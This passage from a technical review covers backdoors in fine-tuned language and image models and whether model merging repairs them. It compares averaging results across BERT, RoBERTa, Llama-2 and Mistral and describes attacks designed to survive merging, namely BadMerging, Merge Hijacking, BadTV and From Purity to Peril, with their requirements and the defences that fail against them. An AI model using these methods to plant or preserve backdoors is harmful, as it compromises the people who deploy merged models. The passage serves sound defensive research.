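Another complication is that networks multiply weights from different layers. Li, Arora and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear network with pre-trained matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. Fine-tuning adds $\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2$, which changes the network's overall matrix by

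$$W_2\,\Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2\,W_1 + \Delta W_2\,\Delta W_1 .$$

If averaging halves both changes, the first two terms halve but the last falls to a quarter, so a backdoor that relied on the last term would fade faster than $1/n$. In RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, the researchers measured the last term for the matrices that determine which words the model relates to each other, and found it was less than 4% of the size of the other two terms together. The effect on any one such pair of matrices should therefore shrink roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

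The whole model is less predictable because its 24 layers have non-linear steps between them. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) notes that this simple addition of task vectors is an assumption, which holds when the models are linearly connected.

### Six BERT models, five of them backdoored

Arora and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on four text datasets:

- **SST-2:** film reviews, positive or negative. The attacker's target was "negative".
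- **OLID:** tweets, offensive or not. The target was "not offensive".
- **AG News:** news articles on four topics. The target was "sports".
- **QNLI:** pairs of a question and a sentence, labelled by whether the sentence contains the answer. The target was that it does.

They used five attacks. The first inserted rare words such as "cf", and the second inserted a fixed sentence, such as "I watched this movie". The third rewrote the text in an unusual sentence structure, and the fourth replaced words with synonyms chosen by a trained program. The fifth, BITE, adds many ordinary words that it has linked to the target label. For each attack, they poisoned 20% of the training data and fine-tuned a model for three passes over the data. They also trained a clean model on each dataset.

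The table shows ASR on SST-2. The columns for five and six models each describe one merged model tested on all five triggers.

| Trigger | No repair | With one clean donor | Five backdoored models | Those five and a clean one | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
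| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| BITE | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |
| Average | 95.0% | 51.3% | 25.5% | 23.1% | 18.4% |

Merging a backdoored model with one clean model left an average ASR of 51.3%, which is far from a repair. Merging five backdoored models reduced ASR much further, even though all five backdoors had the same target label. The researchers concluded that merging backdoored models with each other is more effective than merging one with a clean model, but their comparison also changes the number of models from two to five. The more useful finding is that merging can reduce ASR even when the other models are untrusted. Adding a clean model to the five backdoored ones lowered the average ASR by only 2.4 points.

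Clean accuracy was between 92.7% and 93.1% after every merge, slightly above the 92.4% average of the backdoored models. The six-model average had similar effects on accuracy for the other datasets, but its effect on ASR varied:

| Dataset | ASR, no repair | ASR, six models averaged | ASR, clean model | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.0% | 23.1% | 18.4% | 92.4%, 92.9% |
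| OLID | 96.8% | 50.5% | 42.4% | 83.5%, 84.5% |
| AG News | 91.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 94.4%, 94.5% |
| QNLI | 98.9% | 26.5% | 15.4% | 89.5%, 88.9% |

Even a clean model gave the attacker's label, "not offensive", 42.4% of the time on OLID, so the 50.5% there is less of a failure than it looks. Offensive tweets are the minority in this dataset (240 of 860 in the test set), so an unsure model will tend to answer "not offensive". Some triggers also make that label correct. In one of the paper's examples, the synonym attack changes the insult "clown" to "performer".

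Shen and colleagues' measure, the difference from a clean model, better shows how much of the backdoors remained after merging. The difference was 0.7 points on AG News, 4.7 on SST-2, 8.1 on OLID and 11.1 on QNLI. The result was weakest on QNLI, where the merged model followed the inserted-sentence trigger 28.9% of the time, compared with 11.7% for the clean model.

Arora and colleagues also compared averaging with four other defences. Averaging had the lowest average ASR on SST-2 and AG News, and DAN had the lowest on the other two datasets. DAN tries to detect triggered inputs by comparing the model's internal response to them with its response to clean examples. Averaging's ASR was 23 points higher than DAN's on both of those datasets, although the paper describes it as "closely trailing" DAN. The comparison favours DAN, which had to know exactly how many test inputs were poisoned. DAN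 also filters inputs and leaves the model unrepaired, so its ASR can fall below that of a clean model.

The amount of poisoned data made little difference to the merged model's ASR. When the team poisoned 1% of SST-2 with the synonym attack, the backdoored model had an ASR of 81.2% and the merged model had an ASR of 26.8%. With 20% poisoning, the backdoored model's ASR was 97.9% and the merged model's was 32.0%.

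### How many donors, and which ones?

A defender may not find donors trained on the same dataset. To test this case, Arora and colleagues averaged each backdoored SST-2 model with clean models trained on IMDB film reviews, Yelp business reviews or Amazon product reviews. The table shows ASR after each merge.

| Clean donors | Models in the average | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure | Synonyms | BITE |
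|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 83.9% | 89.9% | 64.3% |
| Yelp | 2 | 84.8% | 72.9% | 71.2% | 82.3% | 57.6% |
| Amazon | 2 | 78.0% | 23.9% | 55.6% | 68.8% | 52.2% |
| IMDB, Yelp | 3 | 53.8% | 30.5% | 46.0% | 62.0% | 50.5% |
| IMDB, Amazon | 3 | 45.8% | 10.5% | 37.6% | 49.0% | 45.6% |
| Yelp, Amazon | 3 | 22.3% | 6.2% | 35.6% | 44.7% | 45.9% |
| All three | 4 | 13.1% | 5.1% | 30.1% | 36.9% | 42.9% |

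One IMDB donor left the rare-word backdoor working 99.5% of the time, but three donors reduced this to 13.1%, close to a clean model's 8.6%. Arora and colleagues attribute the drop to the backdoor becoming a minority pattern as more models join the average.

The choice of donor also matters. Every merge with one donor halves the backdoor's weight change, yet the ASR for rare words ranged from 59.3% with a clean SST-2 donor to 99.5% with the IMDB donor. The $1/n$ argument cannot explain this difference because it does not distinguish between donors. The difference may come from how much training each donor had. IMDB is by far the smallest of the three review collections, so its donor may have moved least from the pre-trained weights.

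As with the curve method, clean accuracy did not indicate whether the repair had worked. Across all 35 merges in the table, it stayed between 90.4% and 92.0%, while ASR ranged from 5.1% to 99.5%.

Two later papers, which share authors with the original, also found that one donor is often not enough. Both propose replacements for plain averaging, which gave the researchers a reason to show its weaknesses. Using RoBERTa-large on SST-2, Li, Arora and colleagues found that averaging with a clean donor trained on the same data left the rare-word backdoor with an ASR of 39.3%. When they averaged the rare-word model with the synonym model, the two backdoors kept ASRs of 74.0% and 50.3%. They write that averaging typically needs three to six models.

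*Cut the Deadwood Out* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2025) used an IMDB donor with RoBERTa-large and got attack success rates (ASRs) of 56% to 84% on SST-2, depending on the attack. On AG News, with a donor trained on BBC news articles, ASRs were between 78% and 98%. The donors did not cause these high ASRs, since the IMDB model alone had an ASR of only 7.4% for rare words.

Averaging with a single other model can nearly remove some image backdoors. Li, Arora and colleagues averaged two backdoored vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, one with a patch trigger and one with a warping trigger. The attack success rates fell to 13.7% and 10.6%, compared with about 10% for a clean model. Averaging the patch model with one whose trigger was a physical object left both rates at about 40%.

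Arora and colleagues' most realistic test used eight BERT-base sentiment models from Hugging Face, whose training they knew little about. Judging by their names, some were trained on tweets and one on poems. The team averaged every pair of these models with a backdoored SST-2 model, giving 28 combinations for each attack. ASR fell substantially below that of the backdoored model alone, and for BITE it nearly reached the level of a clean model. That result is easiest to get for BITE, because its backdoored and clean models have the closest ASRs to begin with (81.5% and 41.4%). The 28 combinations are also not independent tests, since each public model appears in seven of them. Still, the experiment suggests that models from a public repository can weaken a backdoor even if the defender doesn't select among them.

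### Larger models and other merging rules

The team repeated the six-model test with RoBERTa-large and two language models of about seven billion weights each, Llama-2 and Mistral. For Llama-2 and Mistral, they froze the base model and trained only LoRA adapters on two matrices in each attention block. The table gives the mean ASR over the five triggers before and after merging the models.

| Model | SST-2 | QNLI |
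|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 95.0%, 23.1% | 98.9%, 26.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.8%, 19.1% | 98.9%, 14.3% |
| Llama-2, LoRA | 94.6%, 17.0% | 98.3%, 19.0% |
| Mistral, LoRA | 95.2%, 17.0% | 98.8%, 13.4% |

Averaging worked at least as well on the larger models. It is unclear how much of the remaining ASR is due to the backdoors, because the paper gives no clean-model rates for these models. On SST-2, Tong and colleagues later measured an ASR of 7.7% for the synonym attack on a clean Mistral model, while Arora and colleagues' merged Mistral model had 20.7%. The two groups trained their models separately, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that merging did not completely remove the synonym backdoor.

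Arora and colleagues also tried two more elaborate ways of merging. Fisher merging takes a weighted average, giving each weight in each model more importance the more strongly that model's predictions depend on it. TIES discards the smallest changes in each task vector and resolves conflicts where models changed a weight in opposite directions. With six models, the choice of method made little difference. On SST-2, the average ASR was 23.1% with plain averaging, 23.5% with Fisher merging and 22.8% with TIES. The largest differences were on OLID, where the average ASR was 50.5% with plain averaging, 53.3% with Fisher merging and 47.2% with TIES.

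TIES did worse than plain averaging when the donors were few or dissimilar. Arora and colleagues found this with the IMDB, Yelp and Amazon donors. In Li, Arora and colleagues' test with one clean donor, TIES left the rare-word backdoor at 69.2%, compared with 39.3% for plain averaging. The difference probably arises because TIES discards small changes, then averages each weight only over the models that still have a change in the chosen direction. If only the backdoored model has changed a weight much, that change survives at full strength, whereas plain averaging of two models would halve it. TIES is meant to preserve what each model has learned, which includes any backdoor. In a group of six models trained on one task, more models will have changed any given weight, so the result is closer to a plain average.

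### Models that follow instructions

Most of the experiments concern classifiers, but the team also repaired three backdoored language models trained to follow instructions. The team took these models from earlier work and averaged each with one clean model.

| Planted behaviour | Clean model | Backdoored model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging text as positive when a phrase is present | 15% | 92% | 18% |
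| Producing a harmful target string | 0% | 98.5% | 2.0% |
| Mentioning McDonald's in answers | 0.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% |

One clean donor was enough in all three cases, although it had left BERT's rare-word backdoor with a 59.3% attack success rate. One donor may have been enough for the harmful strings because the attack counts only if the model produces the whole string, so changing a few words makes it fail. The McDonald's attack was weak from the start, so it provides little evidence.

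The model with harmful strings came from a competition on detecting such backdoors, and it had lost general ability as well. The team measured this on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Clean model | Backdoored model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 56.4 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 72.5 | 67.4 | 70.4 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 61.8 | 50.0 | 55.5 |
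| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 57.0 | 45.3 | 53.0 |

The merged model's scores on ordinary tasks were close to the midpoint between the other two models, but its ASR was 2.0%, far below the midpoint of 49%. Halving the weight change in this model therefore reduced the backdoor far more than it reduced ordinary abilities. In BERT with the IMDB donor, by contrast, half the weight change preserved the backdoor almost completely.

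The merged model was better than the backdoored one on every benchmark, but it was 6.3 points worse than the clean one on LAMBADA and 4 points worse on ARC-Easy. A defender who already had the clean model would have done better to use it alone. The same objection applies to any test that merges in a trusted model that does the same task. It does not apply to the merges of five backdoored BERT models, because there the defender has no clean model to use instead.

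### When the backdoored model has more training

The formula gives every model an equal share, but models that have trained for longer may have moved further from the base model. Arora and colleagues trained backdoored and clean models for three, six and nine passes over the data and averaged each backdoored model with each clean one. The repair was less effective when the backdoored model had trained for longer than the clean one. The worst of the nine pairings, a nine-pass backdoored model and a three-pass clean one, left an ASR of 67.3%.

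The three-weight network suggests why. Extra training could increase $b$, so that half of a large backdoor has the same effect as all of a small one. The extra training may also have made the model assign a higher probability to the attacker's label.

To check whether this undermined the method, the researchers returned to averaging six models, each trained for three, six or nine epochs. They tested a random 200 of the $3^6 = 729$ possible combinations. The attack success rates varied somewhat but stayed close to the clean model's, and the researchers concluded that the method's effectiveness does not depend on training length.

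That conclusion is too strong. The experiment shows that averaging six models usually compensates for random differences in training, but an attacker would not choose the training length at random. The worst case for the defender is probably one backdoored model trained for nine passes and five donors trained for three. Only five of the 729 combinations are like this, one for each attack, so a sample of 200 would contain one or two of them on average. An attacker could also train for more than nine passes.

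The defender can at least check for this problem by measuring each fine-tuned model's distance from its base model, $\|\theta_k - \theta_{\text{pre}}\|$, which requires no data. If one model is much further from the base than the donors are, the defender could scale down its task vector before averaging or find more donors. This check would not help if the attacker strengthened the backdoor without moving the model further from the base.

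### Is it a free lunch?

Arora and colleagues argue that people already merge models to improve performance, so protection against backdoors is a "cost-free bonus". The evidence largely supports this for someone who already planned to average six models for the same task. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points on average across the four datasets, and the merged model is no larger than one of its parts. Averaging is also quick. Li, Arora and colleagues timed it at ten seconds for two models.

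The difficulty in repairing a suspicious model this way is finding donors. In these experiments, one donor was usually too few for a text classifier. With three to five, most backdoor attacks succeeded little more often than on a clean model. Donors must also share the model's architecture and task, which the researchers list as limitations. Popular combinations of architecture and task have many donors. Tong and colleagues counted 262 BERT-base models and 74 Llama 7B models on Hugging Face trained on SST-2. A company with an unusual task or a less popular base model may find none.

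The defender also doesn't know how many donors are enough, because that depends on the strength of the backdoor and on the donors, and the defender can't measure either directly. Tong and colleagues add that merging many models can reduce accuracy because their changes interfere with one another. Accuracy did not drop with Arora and colleagues' six models, which were all fine-tuned on the same dataset. A drop is more likely when the donors come from different sources, and the cross-domain merges did lose a point or two.

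Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their results are empirical and that they have no theory to predict the best number of models. They also ask whether some models are especially good "antidotes" to a given backdoor. The difference between the IMDB and Amazon donors suggests that some are better than others, but it doesn't show how to recognise them in advance.

Most of the tests used poisoned training data, but in one the team poisoned the pre-trained weights of a BERT model with Kurita and colleagues' method, which aims to make a backdoor survive later fine-tuning. Averaging that model with the other backdoored models removed its backdoor too. But none of the attacks in these experiments were designed with merging in mind. From 2024, researchers designed backdoors to survive averaging, and *From Purity to Peril* describes models that appear harmless separately but form a backdoored model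 when merged. Adding donors dilutes a known backdoor, but it also means the defender has to trust more models.

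## 2024 to 2025: backdoors that survive averaging

A few months after Arora and colleagues proposed averaging as a repair, *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack designed to survive it. The attacker supplies one of the six image classifiers being merged and controls nothing else. Ordinary backdoors had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% to 100% before the merge and at most 28.3% after it, while backdoors designed for merging kept an ASR of at least 96.7%. Over the next year, other groups reported attacks on merged language models, on task vectors that users add or subtract, and on merges of models that look harmless individually.

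### Why an ordinary backdoor fades

Zhang and colleagues worked with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and its text encoder does the same for each class name. CLIP then picks the class whose features are most similar to the picture's. Developers usually fine-tune only the image encoder, so models for different tasks share one text encoder, and a merged model can handle all of their classes.

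If the attacker's model has the task vector $\tau_{\text{adv}}$, the merged weights are

$$\theta' = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{k \neq \text{adv}} \lambda_k \tau_k + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\tau_{\text{adv}},$$

where each $\lambda$ is the share that one model gets. Plain averaging of $n$ models sets every share to $1/n$. Task arithmetic, a common method for merging models of different tasks, uses 0.3 for each model however many there are.

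The team tracked the features of triggered pictures as the attacker's share changed. At a share of 1, the features formed a tight cluster that the model assigned to the attacker's class. As the share fell, they moved steadily away from it, and at zero they were spread out according to what the pictures really showed. An ordinary backdoor fails after merging because a share such as 0.3 leaves most triggered pictures outside the attacker's class.

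BadMerging uses a trigger that already works when the attacker's share of the merged model is zero. A small, carefully chosen patch can push even a clean network's answer towards one class on almost any picture. The attacker looks for such a patch using the public pre-trained model, then fine-tunes their own model so that the patch also works at larger shares.

The three-weight network shows why this defeats dilution. With $b = 1$, averaging four networks brought the triggered output, $1 + 1/n$, below the 1.3 that the attacker needed. Suppose instead that the pre-trained network already responds to one pattern with $b = 0.25$ and that every donor inherits this response. An attacker who uses that pattern as the trigger and raises $b$ to 1 adds only 0.75. Averaging shrinks the added part but not the inherited one, so the output is $1 + 0.25 + 0.75/n$, and the backdoor works with up to 14 networks.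 If the inherited response were above 0.3, the backdoor would work however many donors were averaged.

### How well BadMerging works

In the main test, the attacker's model classified CIFAR-100 images, and the other five models classified cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets. The table shows ASR for a target class in CIFAR-100. RegMean chooses the shares by comparing the models' internal activity, and AdaMerging adjusts them layer by layer using unlabelled images.

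| Attack | Before merging | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary patch | 100% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| Patch optimised during training | 100% | 20.9% | 12.9% | 5.4% | 28.3% |
| BadMerging's trigger, no planted backdoor | 0.5% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 42.2% | 23.2% |
| BadMerging | 100% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 96.7% | 99.5% |

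In the fourth row, the attacker's model has only ordinary training on CIFAR-100, and the trigger almost never fools it. When the team used task arithmetic to merge the other five models without this one, the same trigger worked 96.4% of the time. Fine-tuning on other tasks therefore leaves the weakness to this trigger in place, while clean fine-tuning on the attacked task removes it. The attacker's weight change seems mainly to preserve this existing weakness, which is probably easier than creating a response that survives dilution by itself.

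Merging more models reduced BadMerging's ASR only slightly, from 100% with two tasks to 92.5% with eight. ASR was 94.5% with a larger CLIP model under task arithmetic. Clean accuracy did not reveal the backdoor, since the backdoored merge scored 76.4% and the clean one 76.5%.

Arora and colleagues had averaged models that all did the same task, so Zhang and colleagues tested that case too. As they added models, the ASR of ordinary backdoors dropped quickly to zero, but BadMerging's stayed above 90%. The attacker in this test searched for the trigger on a clean model of the shared task, because donors trained on that task would have removed the weaknesses of the pre-trained model. The attacker must therefore guess which kind of merge to expect. A wrong guess could weaken the attack, since including one clean CIFAR-100 model reduced the success of the trigger alone from 96.4% to 18.2%.

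The attack can also target tasks other than the one the attacker's model was trained for. For example, the attacker can publish a CIFAR-100 model whose trigger makes the merged model classify any traffic sign as a stop sign. This version had an ASR of 89% to nearly 100% across five merging methods and five target classes from other people's tasks. The attacker needed the name of the target class and five pictures of it. A defender who checks the CIFAR-100 model only on CIFAR-100 would not test the task under attack.

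Four existing defences did not stop BadMerging:

- **Neural Cleanse** reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and looks for an outlier. It flags a model that scores above 2, but the backdoored merges scored 0.89 to 1.78.
- **MM-BD** looks for abnormal confidence in one class. It flagged none of the backdoored models, before or after merging.
- **Fine-pruning** removes neurons that matter little for ordinary inputs. When the team pruned the merged model until its accuracy on the task fell below 50%, ASR fell by only about 11 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 points on ImageNet100, another set of photographs.
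- **Scale-up** tries to filter out triggered pictures when they arrive. With a threshold that also rejected 10% of clean pictures, it missed 27% to 61% of the triggered ones.

### Masking suspicious weights during the merge

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, proposed the first merging method designed to resist backdoors when the models do different tasks. They showed that plain averaging is a poor defence in this setting by merging six CLIP models, two of which had backdoors in the satellite-image tasks RESISC45 and EuroSAT. After averaging, the EuroSAT backdoor still worked every time. The backdoors also affected a clean task, recognising house numbers, where triggered pictures got the attacker's label 36% of the time with the clean model before merging and 73% after averaging.

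Their method, defence-aware merging, uses unlabelled pictures from each task and works as follows:

1. Learn a first mask, which marks weights where the tasks interfere with one another.
2. For each task, compute a small change to the pictures that disturbs the merged model's answers. This change stands in for the unknown trigger.
3. Learn a second mask, which marks weights that respond strongly to the change.
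4. Alternate between the masks, balancing accuracy on ordinary pictures against stability on the altered ones.
5. Return the weights marked by either mask to their pre-trained values, and merge the rest.

The table gives results for the merge with two backdoored models. The most accurate earlier method, Concrete with AdaMerging, is similar but lacks the second mask.

| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR, all six tasks | ASR, RESISC45 | ASR, EuroSAT |
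|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate clean models | 91.2% | 24.8% | 42.1% | 24.4% |
| Plain averaging | 71.5% | 53.8% | 86.2% | 100% |
| Fisher merging | 76.3% | 38.9% | 24.5% | 94.6% |
| Concrete with AdaMerging | 85.9% | 37.7% | 46.0% | 95.7% |
| Defence-aware merging | 85.2% | 35.8% | 43.4% | 85.6% |

The new method returned RESISC45 almost to the level of a clean model but failed to repair EuroSAT, where the ASR was still 85.6%. On the two attacked tasks together, Fisher merging had a lower ASR than the new method (59.6% against 64.5%), but its clean accuracy was nine points worse. The second mask reduced the average ASR over all six tasks from 44.8% to 36.1% when four models had backdoors, but by only 1.9 points when two did.

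Adding a clean model of the attacked task had a larger effect than the masks. When the team added one for each of the two backdoored models, the method's average ASR fell to 24.5%, the level of the separate clean models. Averaging as Arora and colleagues did gave 29.5%, compared with 53.8% in the table. The accuracy of this averaging also rose from 71.5% to 83.8%, so the procedure may have differed in other ways, but the result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' evidence that training on the attacked task is what removes a weakness.

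Yang and colleagues then attacked their own method with BadMerging. The average ASR rose from 35.8% to 36.4% with two backdoored models and from 36.1% to 37.1% with four, and they concluded that the defence still worked. The small rise is encouraging, because a trigger that worked every time on a previously clean task, such as handwritten digits, would have raised the six-task average by about 14 points. But a success on EuroSAT would barely change the average, because the first backdoor already worked so often there.

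Against BadMerging, a defence that resets weights to their pre-trained values cannot remove the base model's own response to the trigger. In the three-weight network, it removes the added 0.75 but leaves the inherited 0.25. In real models, the inherited response may be strong.

### Merge Hijacking: a backdoor large enough to share out

BadMerging relies on a weakness in the base model, but an attacker can also make the planted weight change so large that the backdoor still works when averaging leaves only a fraction of it. In the three-weight network, this corresponds to raising $b$ from 1 to 3, which forced the defender to average ten networks instead of four. But a large change can damage the model's ordinary abilities.

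*LoBAM* (2024), a paper on image models, reports that earlier attacks on merging became too weak when the attacker fine-tuned with LoRA. It proposes amplifying the part of the weights that carries the attack. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on language models in *Merge Hijacking*. On Llama-3-8B, LoBAM's stronger setting kept an ASR of 100% after merging, but the attacker's model scored 0% on its advertised task before merging, so anyone who tried it would have rejected it.

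Yuan and colleagues' attack limits this damage by amplifying only part of the backdoor's weight change, which they estimate from several unrelated tasks so that the trigger works whatever task the merged model is performing. They then train the model on its advertised task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The resulting model scored 80.8% on that task, the same as a clean model.

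The Merge Hijacking experiments used LoRA fine-tuning on three open language models of seven to eight billion weights (Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen) and merged models for three tasks. The trigger was a rare string meant to make the model answer with one fixed word. The experiments covered task arithmetic and three merging methods that drop some of each task vector's values (Model Breadcrumbs, DARE and DELLA). Merging reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 0% in all 12 combinations of model and method. Merge Hijacking kept an ASR of 100% with task arithmetic and between 89.2% and 96.8% with the other methods. On Llama-3 with task arithmetic, accuracy on the attacker's task was 74.4% after the merge, compared with 77.8% for a clean merge, and accuracy on the other two tasks fell by a point or less.

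The attack still needs a sufficient share of the merge. ASR remained high when the attacker's model had a 20% share, compared with about 33% for an equal share in a three-model merge, but was low at smaller shares. ASR stayed at 100% as the number of merged tasks rose from two to six. Amplifying the weight change can compensate for a small share only up to a point, because a 50% increase reduced clean accuracy by 9 to 15 points relative to a clean merge. Merging with two public mathematics models also weakened the attack, to an ASR of 81.2% on the attacker's task and 76.8% on mathematics problems.

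Yuan and colleagues also report that BadMerging had an ASR of 0% on language models. This result is weak evidence about BadMerging, because they left out its search for a trigger that already works on the base model, and the ASR was 0% even before merging.

They tested three defences on the merged Llama-3 model. Paraphrasing uses another language model to rewrite each input, which may delete the trigger. CleanGen compares the model's output with a reference model's, word by word, and replaces suspicious words. Fine-pruning here meant training on 300 clean examples and then removing 20% of the weights. Accuracies for the three tasks appear in the same order throughout.

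| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy on the three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74.4%, 84.8%, 84.6% |
| Paraphrasing | 38% to 45% | 74.0%, 83.2%, 82.8% |
| CleanGen | 0% | 65.2%, 59.4%, 56.8% |
| CleanGen, when the attacker wants a wrong label | 70% to 72% | 69.8%, 66.8%, 61.0% |
| Fine-pruning | 100% | 71.6%, 85.4%, 85.4% |

CleanGen catches a fixed word that doesn't belong in the answer, but it is much less effective against a wrong label, which is itself a plausible answer. The loss of accuracy may come partly from the reference model, which the team had fine-tuned to classify news articles. None of the three defences measures how much the weights changed. Comparing each model's distance from the base might expose an amplified backdoor, although the attack changes only some of the weights and an attacker could try to keep the total distance within the normal range. The team did not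 test the defence-aware method of Yang and colleagues.

### Task vectors that users add or subtract

A backdoor that works when a user adds a task vector normally fails when they subtract it, because subtraction reverses the change to each weight. In the three-weight network, adding a vector that contains $b = 1$ gives a triggered output of 2, and subtracting it gives 0.

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BADTV*, put two backdoors in one vector, one that works when the vector is added and one that works when it is subtracted. Suppose the small network has two trigger signals with weights $+1$ and $-1$. Adding the vector makes the first signal raise the output, and subtracting it makes the second do so. In a real model, the two backdoors can interfere, and the researchers found that averaging a vector made for addition with one made for subtraction did not solve this. Their design keeps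 the correlation between the two backdoors low.

The experiments covered two CLIP models whose image encoders split pictures into patches 32 or 16 pixels wide, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt, and five language models with 7 to 14 billion weights, including Llama-3-8B and Phi-4. In each case, the victim's model already contained task vectors that the attacker had not seen. The paper reports near-perfect ASR when the victim added the vector, subtracted it or combined it with others. It also reports that standard backdoor defences failed, as did two designed for task arithmetic, mainly because these severely reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

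The attacker needs the pre-trained weights and data for one task, but not the victim's other vectors or the scale the victim chooses. The attack matters for repair because subtracting a vector is also a way to remove unwanted behaviour. A defender who downloads a vector for toxic text and subtracts it to make a model less toxic could install a backdoor. This danger does not arise if the defender computes the vector from their own training.

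### Harmless alone, backdoored together

The attacks so far leave traces in the attacker's own model that a defender could, in principle, detect. *From Purity to Peril*, which Lijin Wang and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in August 2025, introduces an attack on merges that add task vectors, in which the backdoor appears only after the merge. Hsu and colleagues describe its main advantage as stealth, because it evades detection in the separate models.

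Averaging can create behaviour that neither model has, because a network multiplies weights from different layers. Suppose a small network's response to the trigger is the product $v_1v_2$. One model has $(v_1, v_2) = (2,\ 0)$ and the other has $(0,\ 2)$, so neither responds. Their average is $(1,\ 1)$, which responds with strength 1. This example illustrates the principle, not the paper's method. With further clean models in the average, the response becomes $4/n^2$, which is 0.44 for three models and 0.25 for four. Additional donors would therefore dilute this kind of backdoor faster than an ordinary one, provided they were independent of the attacker.

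Li, Arora and colleagues found that such products of weight changes were small in RoBERTa-large after fine-tuning. But they measured models that were not trained to be merged, so their results do not rule out an attacker making these products large. The problem also extends beyond triggers. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes source models that are each benign but lose their safety training when a user merges them.

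*Backdoor Vectors* (2025) presents sparse backdoor vectors, which use merging to strengthen a backdoor, and proposes subtracting an injected backdoor as a defence.

### What the attacker needs to break each assumption

Repairing a model by averaging assumes that infected models are too few to matter, that the base model is clean, and that the donors are harmless. The table lists these assumptions and two more specific ones, along with the attacks that break them.

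| Assumption | Attack | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| One infected model among several has too little influence | Merge Hijacking | The base model's weights, several public datasets, and one model with a large enough share of the merge |
| The base model does not respond to the trigger | BadMerging | The base model's weights, data for one task, a free choice of trigger, and a correct guess about whether the donors share that task |
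| A donor can affect only its own task | BadMerging aimed at another task | The base model's weights, data for the donor's own task, and the name and a few pictures of the target class |
| Subtracting a task vector cannot plant a behaviour | BadTV | The base model's weights and data for one task |
| Donors that are harmless separately are harmless together | *From Purity to Peril* | Models that the attacker expects the victim to merge together |

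Most of these attacks require no access to the victim's merging procedure. Popular base models are public, and all donors in a merge must share the same base, so the defender cannot dilute a weakness in that base merely by adding more donors. A donor trained cleanly on the attacked task is more useful because that training can remove the weakness, but it does not guarantee safety, as Zhang and colleagues' same-task experiment showed.

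The last attack in the table probably demands more of the attacker, who must get particular models into the same merge. A defender can make this harder by taking donors from unrelated publishers, although one person can publish under several names. Checking each model before the merge is not enough against this attack, and Wang and colleagues call for security checks throughout the merging process. Only a check on the finished model covers the tasks and shares the user chose, but BadMerging evaded two detectors at that stage.

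## 2024 to 2026: repair with a single other model

Averaging usually needs several donors to repair a text classifier, and some defenders can find only one, or none. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers proposed four repairs that need a single other model. Two use only selected parts of a donor. In the other two, the defender makes the second model by pruning the infected one or by training a small clean one.

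| Repair | The other model | Data the defender needs | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module switching | Any model for a related task | 20 to 50 clean examples per class | RoBERTa-large and similar, a few hundred million weights |
| Guided module substitution | Any model for a related task | Part of the poisoned training set | Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen-2.5, 7 billion weights |
| Optimal-transport fusion | A pruned copy of the infected model | None | ResNet-18, about 11 million weights |
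| Fusion with a small clean model | A model the defender trains | 10% of the training data, clean | Llama-2, 13 billion weights |

### Copying half the weights at random

Fine-mixing (2022) replaces randomly chosen weights of the infected model with those of a clean one, then fine-tunes the result on clean data. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) compared it with their own defence, which relies on further training rather than weight-space repair. They replaced half the weights, fine-tuned on 128 clean examples, and measured how often a trigger still made the model answer with insults.

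| Trigger | Llama-2-7B, before and after | Qwen3-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 83.5%, 10.1% | 48.6%, 0.5% |
| Inserted sentence | 96.3%, 41.3% | 82.1%, 2.3% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3%, 80.3% | 87.6%, 59.6% |
| Text rewritten by GPT-4o | 83.5%, 0.5% | 60.6%, 0.0% |

Random copying removed some backdoors but left the sentence-structure trigger mostly working. Tong and colleagues argue that replacing individual weights often fails to break the connections a backdoor uses, and that such methods depend on fine-tuning to restore performance on the clean task. The two newer donor methods therefore move whole modules. Here, a module is one of the six weight matrices in each transformer layer. Four (query, key, value and output) form the attention block, which relates words to one another, and two form the feed-forward block that follows.

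### Module switching

Li, Arora and colleagues treat a backdoor as a shortcut through particular modules from the trigger to the attacker's label. Two backdoored models rarely have their shortcuts in the same place, so a model built from alternating modules of both should contain neither shortcut in full.

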